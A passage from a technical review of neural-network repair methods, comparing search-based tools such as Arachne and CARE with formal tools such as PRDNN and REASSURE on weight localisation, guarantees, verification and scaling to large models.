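DeepFD's recall doubled although its answers had not changed. Some of the increase may be luck, because Kim and colleagues compared each answer with whichever fix it matched best, and many programs had dozens of fixes. Even so, the result suggests that planted-weight tests may reject correct answers, because they accept only one.

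There are also some reasons for caution about GPT-4's lead. It averaged 6.5 answers per program, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were correct, even counting the alternative fixes. The nine real bugs came from public forum posts, so their solutions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

None of these results can show whether Arachne or CARE identifies the right weights, because the known fault is in the training program rather than in particular weights. If the learning rate was too high, for example, it affected every weight in the network, so there is no small set of faulty weights to find.

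### Do repeated runs choose the same weights?

Without a known location, experimenters can still check whether a method is consistent. The 30 runs of Arachne on cats labelled as dogs belonged to a larger test in 2019 by Sohn and colleagues, which covered the three most frequent errors in each of three networks as well as random mixtures of errors:

| Network | Weights selected per run | Different weights in 30 runs, one type of error | Different weights in 30 runs, mixed errors |
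|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.6 to 5.0 | 52 to 71 | 101 |
| German traffic signs | 4.2 to 5.4 | 63 to 72 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 68 to 86 | 145 |

The most consistent case was shirts labelled as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, where about 149 selections included only 52 different weights. Random selections from the output layer's 2,560 weights would have included about 145. Part of the difference arises because gradient loss is usually largest for the two labels the network confuses. But random selections from the 512 weights leading to those two labels would still have included about 129, so Arachne was choosing particular neurons as well as particular labels.

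A tool that gives consistent answers can still be wrong. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT gave the same output in all 20 runs but had the lowest recall, while GPT-4 had the highest recall even though its answers varied between runs.

CARE's neuron scores depend on which inputs are sampled, so they can vary by chance between runs. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the selected neurons stayed the same from run to run. If different sets of neurons gave equally good repairs, we would have reason to doubt that any one set was responsible.

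### Arachne with other selections

Most of the evidence for localisation comes from repairing the same network with different selections of weights. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues repeated their 30 attempts to correct a single misclassified image, once choosing the weights by gradient loss alone and once at random. By their strict standard, which allows no breakage, the full method succeeded in 37% of attempts on CIFAR-10, gradient loss alone in 20% and random selection in none. On traffic signs, the rates were 63%, 27% and zero.

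These comparisons were uneven. The two simpler methods could change only as many weights as there were negative inputs, here one, while the full method could change every weight on the Pareto front. With 20 candidate weights for a single image, even random scores would put between three and four on the front, so some of the full method's advantage may come from having more weights to adjust. The sample was also small. On CIFAR-10, the full method corrected the image 11 times and gradient loss seven times, a difference that could easily be chance.

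Sohn and colleagues corrected the imbalance in 2022 by giving every method the same number of weights with which to repair a random tenth of each network's errors:

| Network | Selection | Errors repaired | Positive inputs broken | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full method | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| | Gradient loss | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
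| Fashion-MNIST | Full method | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| | Gradient loss | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| German traffic signs | Full method | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| | Gradient loss | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

The ranking of the selection methods depends on whether we count repaired errors or the net result. Random selection repaired the fewest errors on every network, but it gave the best net result on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST because it changed so little. Gradient loss repaired the most errors on those two networks but also broke the most inputs. The clearest support for the full method comes from traffic signs, where it repaired the most errors and had the best net result.

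On Fashion-MNIST, Arachne's search repaired 5.4% of the errors when it changed eight random weights, which is more than half of the full method's repair rate. The choice of weights therefore explains only part of Arachne's repair rate on that network.

All these results come from experiments with the default α of 10. With gradient loss, a lower α might have reduced the damage and still repaired as many errors as the full method. To find out, Sohn and colleagues would have had to vary α for each selection and compare the repair rates at the same break rate.

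### CARE with other selections

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison for CARE. They repaired each network by changing CARE's neurons, the same number of neurons chosen by gradient, the same number chosen at random, and finally all the neurons. For the fairness repairs, this table gives the reduction in the gap between groups, followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points:

| Network and feature | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
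|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 72.2%, 3.2 | 99.5%, 12.2 | 99.5%, 14.2 | 100%, 13.2 |
| Census, age | 30.5%, 2.2 | 94.9%, 18.2 | 99.9%, 10.2 | 98.5%, 14.2 |
| Census, gender | 46.2%, 2.2 | 66.9%, 14.2 | 73.8%, 11.2 | 92.3%, 10.2 |
| Credit, age | 99.2%, 0 | 13.7%, 40.0 | 43.2%, 12.0 | 2.7%, 35.0 |
| Credit, gender | 28.5%, 0 | 73.5%, 20.0 | 59.9%, 19.0 | 13.5%, 42.0 |
| Bank, age | 94.9%, 1.3 | 93.0%, 2.3 | 65.6%, 4.3 | 100%, 6.3 |

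On the census network, repairing random neurons improved fairness more than repairing the neurons CARE chose, for all three features. For race, random neurons removed 99.5% of the gap between groups and lowered accuracy by 14 points, while CARE's removed 72.2% and lowered it by 3. A network can remove the gap entirely by making the same prediction for everyone, which would make it useless. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would be 76% accurate. After the repair for race, the network was 74% accurate with random neurons and 76% with neurons chosen by gradient, so both versions may have been making the same prediction for nearly everyone.

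CARE's patch is clearly more useful in practice, but a single trade-off setting cannot establish which selection is better. For race, Sun and colleagues set α to 0.1, which gives accuracy little weight. As a rough check, we can put the remaining gap between groups into CARE's fitness formula as the misbehaviour, where lower scores are better:

CARE's neurons: 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.026

Random neurons: 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026

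The actual search counts how many pairs of people receive different predictions when only the protected feature differs, so its scores would differ from this approximation. Under the approximation, the two patches are about equally good at α = 0.1. CARE's patch is better at a higher α, and the random patch is better at a lower α.

The result for gender, where α was 0.8, is harder to explain. When the neurons were chosen at random, the network lost 11 points of accuracy, which makes the fitness worse by 0.09. The share of pairs with different predictions would have to fall by about 45 points to offset this, which seems unlikely when the gap between women and men was only 1.3 points. According to the published description, the swarm starts from the original weights and keeps a record of the best position it has visited, so it should have returned the original network instead of this patch.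 Some of the poor results for the other selections may therefore come from problems in the search.

The comparison with gradients has another weakness. The gradient method ranked neurons by their effect on the favourable prediction, whereas CARE ranked them by the network's unfairness when each neuron was held fixed. Accuracy probably depends on the neurons with the largest effect on the prediction, so it is unsurprising that changing them reduced accuracy. To compare interventions with gradients fairly, Sun and colleagues would have needed to use the gradient of the unfairness measure.

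The evidence for CARE's selection is much stronger for backdoors and collision avoidance. This table gives the reduction in the attack's success rate or in safety violations:

| Network | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, traffic signs | 100% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| Backdoor, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
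| Collision avoidance, first network | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 57.1% |
| Collision avoidance, second network | 100% | 92.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| Collision avoidance, third network | 100% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 90.7% |

The neurons CARE selected gave the best repair in all six cases. Accuracy fell by less than a point in every case except one, when repairing random neurons lowered the Fashion-MNIST network's accuracy by six points. The SHARPEN experiments showed a similar contrast between top-ranked and random neurons for backdoors.

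The last column shows that these comparisons measure how easily a search finds a good patch. A search over all the neurons could in principle find any patch that a search over CARE's neurons can find, so with unlimited time it should do at least as well. It did worse because Sun and colleagues gave it the same amount of time to search many more weights. CARE's selection is valuable for making the search easier, but the selected neurons need not have caused the misbehaviour.

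Some numbers in the paper's text do not match its table. For random neurons on the collision-avoidance networks, the text gives an average reduction of 36.6%, but the three results in the table average 24.4%. For the gradient method on the third of these networks, the text gives a reduction of more than 90%, but the table gives 14.5%. Sun and colleagues mention correcting a bug that affected this network, so some numbers in the text probably predate the correction.

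### Does blame predict where an edit works?

If localisation finds the right place to make a change, editing a component with a higher score should work better. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it could complete correctly.

The experimenters located each fact with a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then copied the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy run. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

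For each fact, Hase and colleagues also used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model give a new, false answer. They tried this in nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Tracing did not predict which edits would succeed. The correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

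ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when more variation was left. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most consistently when the task was to make the model recall a fact from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

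They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has accumulated in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where the model carries a fact without identifying the best place to change it. They tested only two models, on short factual statements in English, with methods that work on whole layers, so the result may not apply to individual weights in an image classifier.

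*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports a related result for a method that localises facts with gradients. Localising only a quarter of the facts made little difference to the success of the edits and did less damage to unrelated knowledge. The paper attributes this to models storing similar facts in similar places. The result would also make sense if the exact place mattered little.

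Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that the apparent value of localisation can depend on how good the edit is. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between words, and selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed adjustment to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) looked like strong evidence that the selected heads controlled truthfulness.

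Wang and Veitch then trained the adjustments to favour true answers instead of calculating them from the activations. The selected heads now worked about as well as all the heads together, but so did many of the random sets. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The calculated adjustments had probably favoured the selected heads because they came from the same activations used to select those heads.

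Their edits are less local than they may seem. An edit to one head changes only what that head passes on, but the strength of the change depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can use information from the other heads. It also has about 4,200 adjustable numbers, whereas Arachne usually changes about a dozen weights.

The size of the edit may explain why random selection works much better in some of these experiments than in others. A dozen random weights have little influence on the output of a large image network, however good the search is, and changing them repaired almost nothing in Arachne's tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The REPTRAN experiments on transformers fit this explanation, because the method of ranking weights mattered much more when the list had 11 weights than when it had 472. CARE changes whole neurons, and in its small census network, changing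 even randomly chosen neurons could remove most of the unfairness.

Arachne's gradient loss should also be more useful for repair than causal tracing, because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, whereas tracing measures where information passes through the network. CARE's score is closer to tracing, because it intervenes on activations rather than weights. Neither tool's experiments establish whether random weights would still do worse than localised ones with a stronger search. Testing this would require optimising each selection of weights as thoroughly as Wang and Veitch did, instead of stopping after ten rounds without improvement.

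## What can formal repair guarantee that search cannot?

Formal repair computes a patch by solving constraints, so that a stated specification provably holds afterwards. "Provable" can refer to any of five guarantees, and most tools give only some of them:

- Every input on a given list gets the right output.
- A property holds at every point of a region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs.
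- The change to the network is the smallest possible by some measure.
- Behaviour outside the repaired region stays the same (locality).
- The method finds a repair whenever one exists (completeness).

Search can also establish the guarantee for listed inputs. After Arachne or CARE returns a patch, running the network on those inputs shows with certainty which ones it now gets right. But no number of such tests can rule out failures elsewhere in a region, and a failed search does not prove that no patch exists.

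### Two signs as linear inequalities

Formal repair is easiest when only the last layer changes. The activations entering this layer stay fixed, so each score is a weighted sum of known numbers, and requiring one score to exceed another gives a linear inequality in the weights. Minimising a linear quantity under such inequalities is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly.

In the toy network, sign 1 is the faded stop sign that the network misreads (h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.7), and sign 6 is a speed-limit sign that it reads correctly (h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.8). Let *u* be the weight from h₁ to the stop score minus the weight from h₁ to the speed score, and let *v* be the same difference for h₂. Originally u = 1 and v = −1. If the right label must win by at least 0.01, the two signs require

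0.4u + 0.7v ≥ 0.01

0.5u + 0.8v ≤ −0.01

The solution with the smallest maximum weight change is u = −0.5 and v = 0.3, which changes no weight by more than 0.75. The faded sign now scores 0.555 for stop and 0.545 for speed, and sign 6 scores 0.645 for stop and 0.655 for speed, so the network labels both signs correctly.

It is still a bad repair, because *u* is now negative. This makes h₁ count against the stop label, so the network misreads signs 3, 4 and 5, the three positive inputs that were not on the list. The inequalities also need the margin. If they allowed ties, the smallest repair would set all four weights to 0.5, and the two scores would be equal for every sign.

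Adding sign 3 to the list (h₁ = 1.6, h₂ = 0) requires *u* to be positive. Multiplying the inequality for sign 1 by 8 and the one for sign 6 by 7 gives 3.2u + 5.6v > 0 and 3.5u + 5.6v < 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.3u < 0, so *u* would also have to be negative. Therefore no last-layer patch can correct sign 1 and keep signs 3 and 6 right. A failed search would leave open whether more rounds could have found one.

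### Finding the smallest change with a verifier

A change to an earlier layer passes through neurons that switch on and off, so the inequalities are no longer linear. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, handle this with a verifier, a program that normally takes a fixed network and either finds an input that violates a property or proves that none exists. They fix the input instead and use the verifier to search for the weight changes.

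In their example, a small network gives the input (3, 4) the second of two labels, and the goal is the first. With changes w₁ to w₄ to the weights of the first layer, the two hidden neurons compute

max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

The repair succeeds if the first value is at least as large as the second. The verifier checks whether this is possible with no change larger than a limit δ, and a binary search finds the smallest δ that works. That limit is 2/7, or about 0.29, but at that point both neurons are zero and the labels tie. The first label wins outright only if δ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

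To make a property hold over a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues alternate between repair and verification. They correct the known counterexamples, verify the new network, add any counterexample that the verifier finds and repeat. If the loop ends, the property holds throughout the region. The change is also the smallest possible within one layer, because any network with the property must handle the collected counterexamples correctly.

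The method can be slow. Verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and each listed input adds another copy of the network to the query. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that the method repaired only three points of an aircraft network after running for a few days. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to changes in several layers.

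Even the smallest change to a network's weights can change its behaviour greatly. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) examined digit classifiers from which Goldberger and colleagues had removed watermarks. These are secret inputs with odd labels that let an owner recognise a network. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after one watermark was removed, to 57.1% after five and to 5.1% after 100, which is worse than guessing among ten digits.

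### PRDNN: separating activations from values

PRDNN, the tool that Sotoudeh and Thakur built, makes any single layer as easy to repair as the last layer. Their example network has one input *x*. For positive *x*, its output is b − a, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1) are two neurons. Changing the weight from *x* to *b* from 1 to 2 makes *b* grow faster but also switch on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. This shift in the switching point makes the repair problem non-linear.

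PRDNN prevents the shift by keeping two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output with those neurons on, and PRDNN changes the weights only there. The output then depends linearly on the changes to any one layer. Suppose that it must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. With changes Δa and Δb to the weights into the two neurons and *d* to the constant in *b*, the conditions are

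−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δa ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δa + 1.5Δb + d ≤ 0

The solution with the smallest total change is Δa = 0.6, Δb = 1.13 and d = 0. In general, the solver either returns the smallest change to the chosen value-channel layer that satisfies the specification or proves that no change to that layer can satisfy it.

The same method extends to regions of inputs. A network of ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, ·), divides the input space into linear regions. Within each one, the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input. If a linear function stays within the permitted range at the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided region), it stays within that range everywhere inside. PRDNN never moves the boundaries between linear regions, so it only needs to constrain the output at the corners. To keep the example's output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5,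 it checks 0.5, 1.5 and both sides of 1, and the single change Δa = −0.2 is enough.

PRDNN checks x = 1 from both sides because the repaired output can jump there. After the earlier repair of two points, the output approaches −1.6 from the left of x = 1 and −0.47 from the right, although the original network has no jump. Fu and Li object to this discontinuity. It would be a serious drawback in a controller, because a negligible difference in a sensor reading should not change the output by more than 1.

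Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested PRDNN on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, using 752 photographs that such networks commonly misclassify. Before repair, the network classified 18.6% of them correctly. PRDNN could correct all 752 by editing any one of seven layers. It proved that no edit to either of two other layers could do so, and it ran out of time on one more. With the best layer, the repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Two runs of fine-tuning, which continues training the network on the photographs to be corrected, also fixed all 752 but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13.4 and 15.4 points.

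### REASSURE: patching one region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds the output of a small patch network to the original output. One part of the patch is a linear correction, found by linear programming, that makes the property hold throughout the faulty linear region while keeping the largest change in output as small as possible. The other part, the support network, equals 1 inside that region and drops steeply to 0 outside it, which switches the correction off.

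Their worked example contains a slip. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should have an output between 0 and 2, but its output reaches 3 at (1, 1). In the faulty region the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the printed correction is −x₁/2 − x₂/2. This lowers the output at (1, 1) to 2, but at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the region, it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is below the allowed range. A correction of 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3 would work, because it multiplies the original output by two-thirds. The theorem is unaffected, because the linear program has a constraint at every corner, which rules out the printed correction.

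With a steep enough support network, REASSURE changes nothing in linear regions that do not touch the repaired one, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still satisfy it. Fu and Li tested this on a digit classifier by repairing some of its misread test images:

| Images repaired | Accuracy after REASSURE | Accuracy after PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
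| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so 100 repaired images account for the whole gain of one percentage point. REASSURE did not measurably change accuracy on other images, probably because each linear region covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

In a small network the linear regions are large, so a repair can also change outputs that were already correct. Both hidden neurons of the toy network are on for signs 1, 2, 5 and 6, so all four are in one linear region. If the specification requires "stop" throughout the region around the faded sign, REASSURE will correct signs 1 and 2 but break 5 and 6. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports a similar problem in its own networks, which performed significantly worse inside the regions that REASSURE repaired.

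The network also grows with every repair. Fu and Li repaired 87 regions of a small collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters. The repairs added an average of 66 parameters each, about 5,700 in total. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas PRDNN lowered it to 85.6%.

### APRNN and NNrepair

PRDNN doubles the number of parameters and REASSURE adds neurons, so software built for the original network may not run the repaired one. APRNN, which Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) presented in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, changes only the values of existing parameters. The user describes a polytope by its corners, and the repaired network satisfies the specification at every point inside. This guarantee is harder to achieve than in PRDNN because ordinary weights also determine where neurons switch. Checking the corners is enough only if APRNN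 also controls the switching inside the polytope.

Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is more efficient, scales better and generalises better than PRDNN and REASSURE, but in the SHARPEN experiments it reduced a traffic-sign network's accuracy by over a fifth. Three of the same researchers, Nawas, Tao and Thakur, later developed a version for vision transformers, described in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. It guarantees the correct label for every image on a given list, again without changing the architecture.

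NNrepair also uses a constraint solver, but its guarantee is much weaker. For a last-layer repair, Usman and colleagues gave the solver five misclassified and five correctly classified images for each class. A solution guarantees the right label for those ten images, but only in the "expert" network for that class.

For an earlier layer, NNrepair requires the neurons to match an on-off pattern typical of correctly classified images of the class, instead of constraining the label. The Prophecy tool (*Prophecy*, 2025) infers these patterns from examples, so matching one makes the right label likely but not certain, unless a verifier proves that the pattern always leads to that label.

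Combining the experts can undo even the guarantee for the listed images. In one example from Usman and colleagues, the constraints require a weight to fall by at least 0.32, and the solver lowers it by 0.4. One of their merging methods averages the experts' changes. If a second expert does not change this weight, averaging lowers it by only 0.2, which violates the constraint.

The methods compare as follows:

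| Method | Listed inputs correct | Property on a whole region | Smallest change | Elsewhere unchanged | Finds a repair if one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal modification | yes | if the loop ends | in one layer's weights | no | within one layer |
| PRDNN | yes | for ReLU-type networks | in one layer's weights | no | within one layer of the value channel |
| REASSURE | yes | for ReLU-type networks | in the output | beyond the neighbouring regions | yes, by adding neurons |
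| APRNN | yes | yes | not in general | no | not in general |
| NNrepair | in each last-layer expert | no | no | no | only for the selected weights |
| Arachne and CARE | by testing afterwards | no | no | no | no |

Fu and Li list minimal modification and PRDNN as incomplete. The papers that introduced these methods claim completeness only for changes to one layer, and some faults need changes in several layers. APRNN's entries for the smallest change and for completeness are inferences. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, so a fast tool that keeps the architecture is unlikely to find every possible repair.

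### CARE on the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each takes five measurements of an encounter and recommends one of five manoeuvres. Sun and colleagues used CARE to repair three of them, each of which violates a known safety property. For each network they drew 10,000 random counterexamples to the property and 10,000 inputs that the network handled correctly:

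| Network | Counterexamples still violating the property | Correct inputs that now violate it |
|---|---|---|
| N₂,₉ | 0.65% | 0% |
| N₃,₃ | 0% | 0% |
| N₁,₉ | 0.01% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues call a network "violation-free" if its violation rate is below a chosen threshold. But each property applies to every input in a region, so one counterexample refutes it. The repaired N₂,₉ has a violation rate of 0.65%, which is 65 counterexamples, and the repaired N₁,₉ has a rate of 0.01%, which is one, so neither network satisfies its property.

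They also compared CARE with PRDNN on the same samples and reported an average improvement of 99.6% for CARE and 97.4% for PRDNN. The three rates in the table imply 99.8% for CARE, so the figures may come from different runs. More importantly, this comparison does not test what PRDNN guarantees. The property of N₂,₉ covers a five-dimensional region, but on networks of this size PRDNN can find linear regions in at most two dimensions. In their own experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore proved the property on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the region. Of 5,466 counterexamples outside these slices, 290 (5.3%) remained after the repair.

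PRDNN proved that infinitely many inputs on ten slices are safe, but it did not prove the full property. CARE corrected a larger share of the sampled counterexamples without proving anything about any slice.

### What 10,000 samples can show

The best result is for N₃,₃, which had no violations in 10,000 samples. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. For *n* samples without a violation, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion samples without a violation.

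The calculation assumes that the search did not use the samples. CARE's fitness function also measures violations on a large random sample, and Sun and colleagues do not say whether they used separate samples for the final test. If they reused the same samples, the search may have fitted the patch to them, and the limit of 0.03% does not apply.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. These samples came from the original network's counterexamples, so the limit applies to the share of those counterexamples that still cause violations after repair. Inputs that the original network handled correctly need a separate limit, which the other 10,000 samples provide. Neither sample measures how often a violation would occur in flight, because real encounters follow a different distribution.

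Random sampling can easily miss small regions of failure. Suppose the remaining violations fill a box that spans 1% of the range of each of the five inputs. The box takes up one ten-billionth of the region, so 10,000 uniformly random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Aircraft could still encounter it regularly if a common approach path passes through it. A proof for the whole region would rule out such a box, whatever the distribution of encounters.

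### What a proof costs and leaves out

The strongest guarantees hold only for fairly small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification still scales only to small and medium-sized models. REASSURE can repair larger ones by attaching its patch at a later layer, as Fu and Li did for an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. But the patch then affects all images with similar internal features, so the tool no longer guarantees locality in the space of images. Repairing the classifier on 50 photographs lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%.

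The region guarantees of PRDNN and REASSURE also require piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. With a smooth function such as tanh, the output can curve out of the permitted range between two corners of the region, even if both corners satisfy the property. PRDNN can still repair a list of points in such a network, because it can replace the curve with its tangent at each point.

A proof about one region does not prevent drawdown, the loss of correct behaviour on inputs outside the repair's target. Fu and Li used PRDNN to edit the last layer of the small collision-avoidance network so that it advised "strong right" whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left. They checked the repaired network against the mirror-image rule, "strong left" for an intruder from the right. After they repaired 20 or more faulty regions, 66% of the regions that had satisfied the mirror-image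 rule violated it, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 70.5%. Editing the first layer instead caused much less drawdown.

The proof also covers only the specification as written. Ranges of distances and angles can define "near and approaching from the left", but nobody can define the set of all photographs of stop signs this way. As a substitute for such a definition, Sotoudeh and Thakur took 100 pairs of images of handwritten digits, each with a clean image and a foggy version of it, and required the right label at every point on the line between the two. PRDNN proved this for all 100 lines, and so for infinitely many images. On 10,000 other foggy images, which the proof did not cover, accuracy rose from 19.5% to at most 65.5%.

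A solver may be unable to encode even a precise property. The property of N₂,₉ allows either of two manoeuvres, and a linear program cannot express an either-or condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore had to require whichever of the two the original network ranked higher at each corner. This requirement is stricter than the real property and could make a possible repair look impossible. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* likewise notes that REASSURE cannot handle if-then conditions.

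*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to unfairness, a defect that CARE and FairFLRep reduce by search. Here, too, the value of a guarantee depends on how fairness is defined, because treating matched individuals alike does not ensure equal outcomes across groups.

### Verifying a patch after the search

A developer can also use search to find the patch and then run a formal verifier on the patched network. If the verifier proves the property, it holds throughout the region, however the patch was found. CARE's algorithm includes a step called verification, but for safety properties this step checks whether the violation rate is below the threshold. A formal verifier would have rejected the repaired N₂,₉ and N₁,₉.

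When the proof fails, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which the developer can add to the negative inputs before searching again. Goldberger and colleagues use a similar loop with an exact repair step. With search instead, the loop no longer guarantees the smallest change and may run indefinitely without showing that no repair exists. However, search can change several layers at once and balance aims that are hard to write as constraints, such as overall accuracy.

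Verification is useful when the repair must hold over a region of inputs, as in the aircraft networks. For a list of images, it adds nothing to running the network on them. For an image classifier, the region could be a small neighbourhood around each negative input. Verifying the network there would show that the correction also holds for slight changes to the image.

A verifier could also check what the patch breaks. Given both the original and patched networks, it would search the region for an input that the original handles correctly and the patched one does not. If no such input exists, the break rate for that region is exactly zero. The query would be about twice as large as one for the patched network alone, and it would still need a written rule for what counts as correct.

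Verifiers are complicated programs that may have bugs, so some also produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Until recently, this was incompatible with abstraction, a technique that makes large networks manageable by verifying a simpler network whose possible outputs include those of the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine the two, though they describe the work as preliminary. Existing tools can produce the proof for the simpler network, and the new method adds a proof that the simplification was valid.

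Checking the finished network is worthwhile after a formal repair too. Solvers tend to return solutions at the edge of what the constraints allow, as with the faded sign's margin of 0.01, and a rounding error could push an output over that edge. Checking would also catch mistakes like the one in Fu and Li's printed example, where the output at one corner is −0.3.

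## Do these methods work on large modern networks?

There is little evidence that Arachne or CARE works on large networks. The largest network on which researchers have tested Arachne appears to be a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, where it repaired 17% of the targeted errors. For CARE, the largest appears to be VGG16, with about 134 million weights, where it ran for 11 hours with almost no effect. Since 2025, researchers have repaired some faults in language models with up to 27 billion weights, but they did so by changing units larger than single weights or by using a language model to diagnose the fault.

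### How the cost grows

CARE tests hidden neurons one at a time. On its census network, it probably tested each with about 100 inputs. The table uses the same number for two larger networks and counts runs, each of which sends one input through the network once. The last column assumes 1,000 repair inputs and CARE's maximum of 2,000 candidate patches (20 particles for 100 rounds).

| Network | Hidden neurons | Runs to score the neurons | Runs to test the patches |
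|---|---|---|---|
| Census network | 124 | 12,400 | 2 million |
| Vision transformer, 12 blocks | 36,864 | 3.7 million | 2 million |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model | 86,016 | 8.6 million | 2 million |

Each run also takes longer in a larger network. Doubling the number of layers therefore makes CARE's localisation take about four times as long, because there are twice as many neurons to test and each test takes twice as long. Arachne avoids this problem because one backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. SHARPEN also needs only one backward pass per input to rank neurons, whereas sampling-based estimates of Shapley values need thousands of evaluations, according to *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*.

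The search doesn't need more runs for a larger network than for a small one, as long as the list of weights stays short. But a dozen weights have little influence in a large network, and Sohn and colleagues chose Arachne's population size of 100 for lists of fewer than about 30 weights.

Language models need even more computation, because they must run once for every token (a word or part of a word) they write. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems in a maths test. Scoring every neuron in the model on 100 such problems would take about 260 billion runs. Testing Arachne's maximum of 10,000 patches on 100 problems each would take about 30 billion.

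### Searching in transformers

To keep the search manageable, REPTRAN changes only 472 weights in one block of the vision transformer, about 0.01% of that block. It repaired up to 95% of the targeted errors, compared with at most 44% for Arachne. Ishimoto and colleagues kept Arachne's settings for differential evolution, so a population of 100 can work with far more than 30 weights. REPTRAN was also faster, averaging 476 seconds against Arachne's 621, even though it searched more than 40 times as many weights. The time depends mainly on how many patches the search tests and how many images it tests them on, rather than on the number of weights in each patch.

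For language models, each patch can take so long to test that searching through many of them is impractical. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce gender bias in six language models by switching off some of their attention heads. A model can have over a thousand heads, and testing one combination takes several minutes. At three minutes each, 10,000 combinations would take about three weeks.

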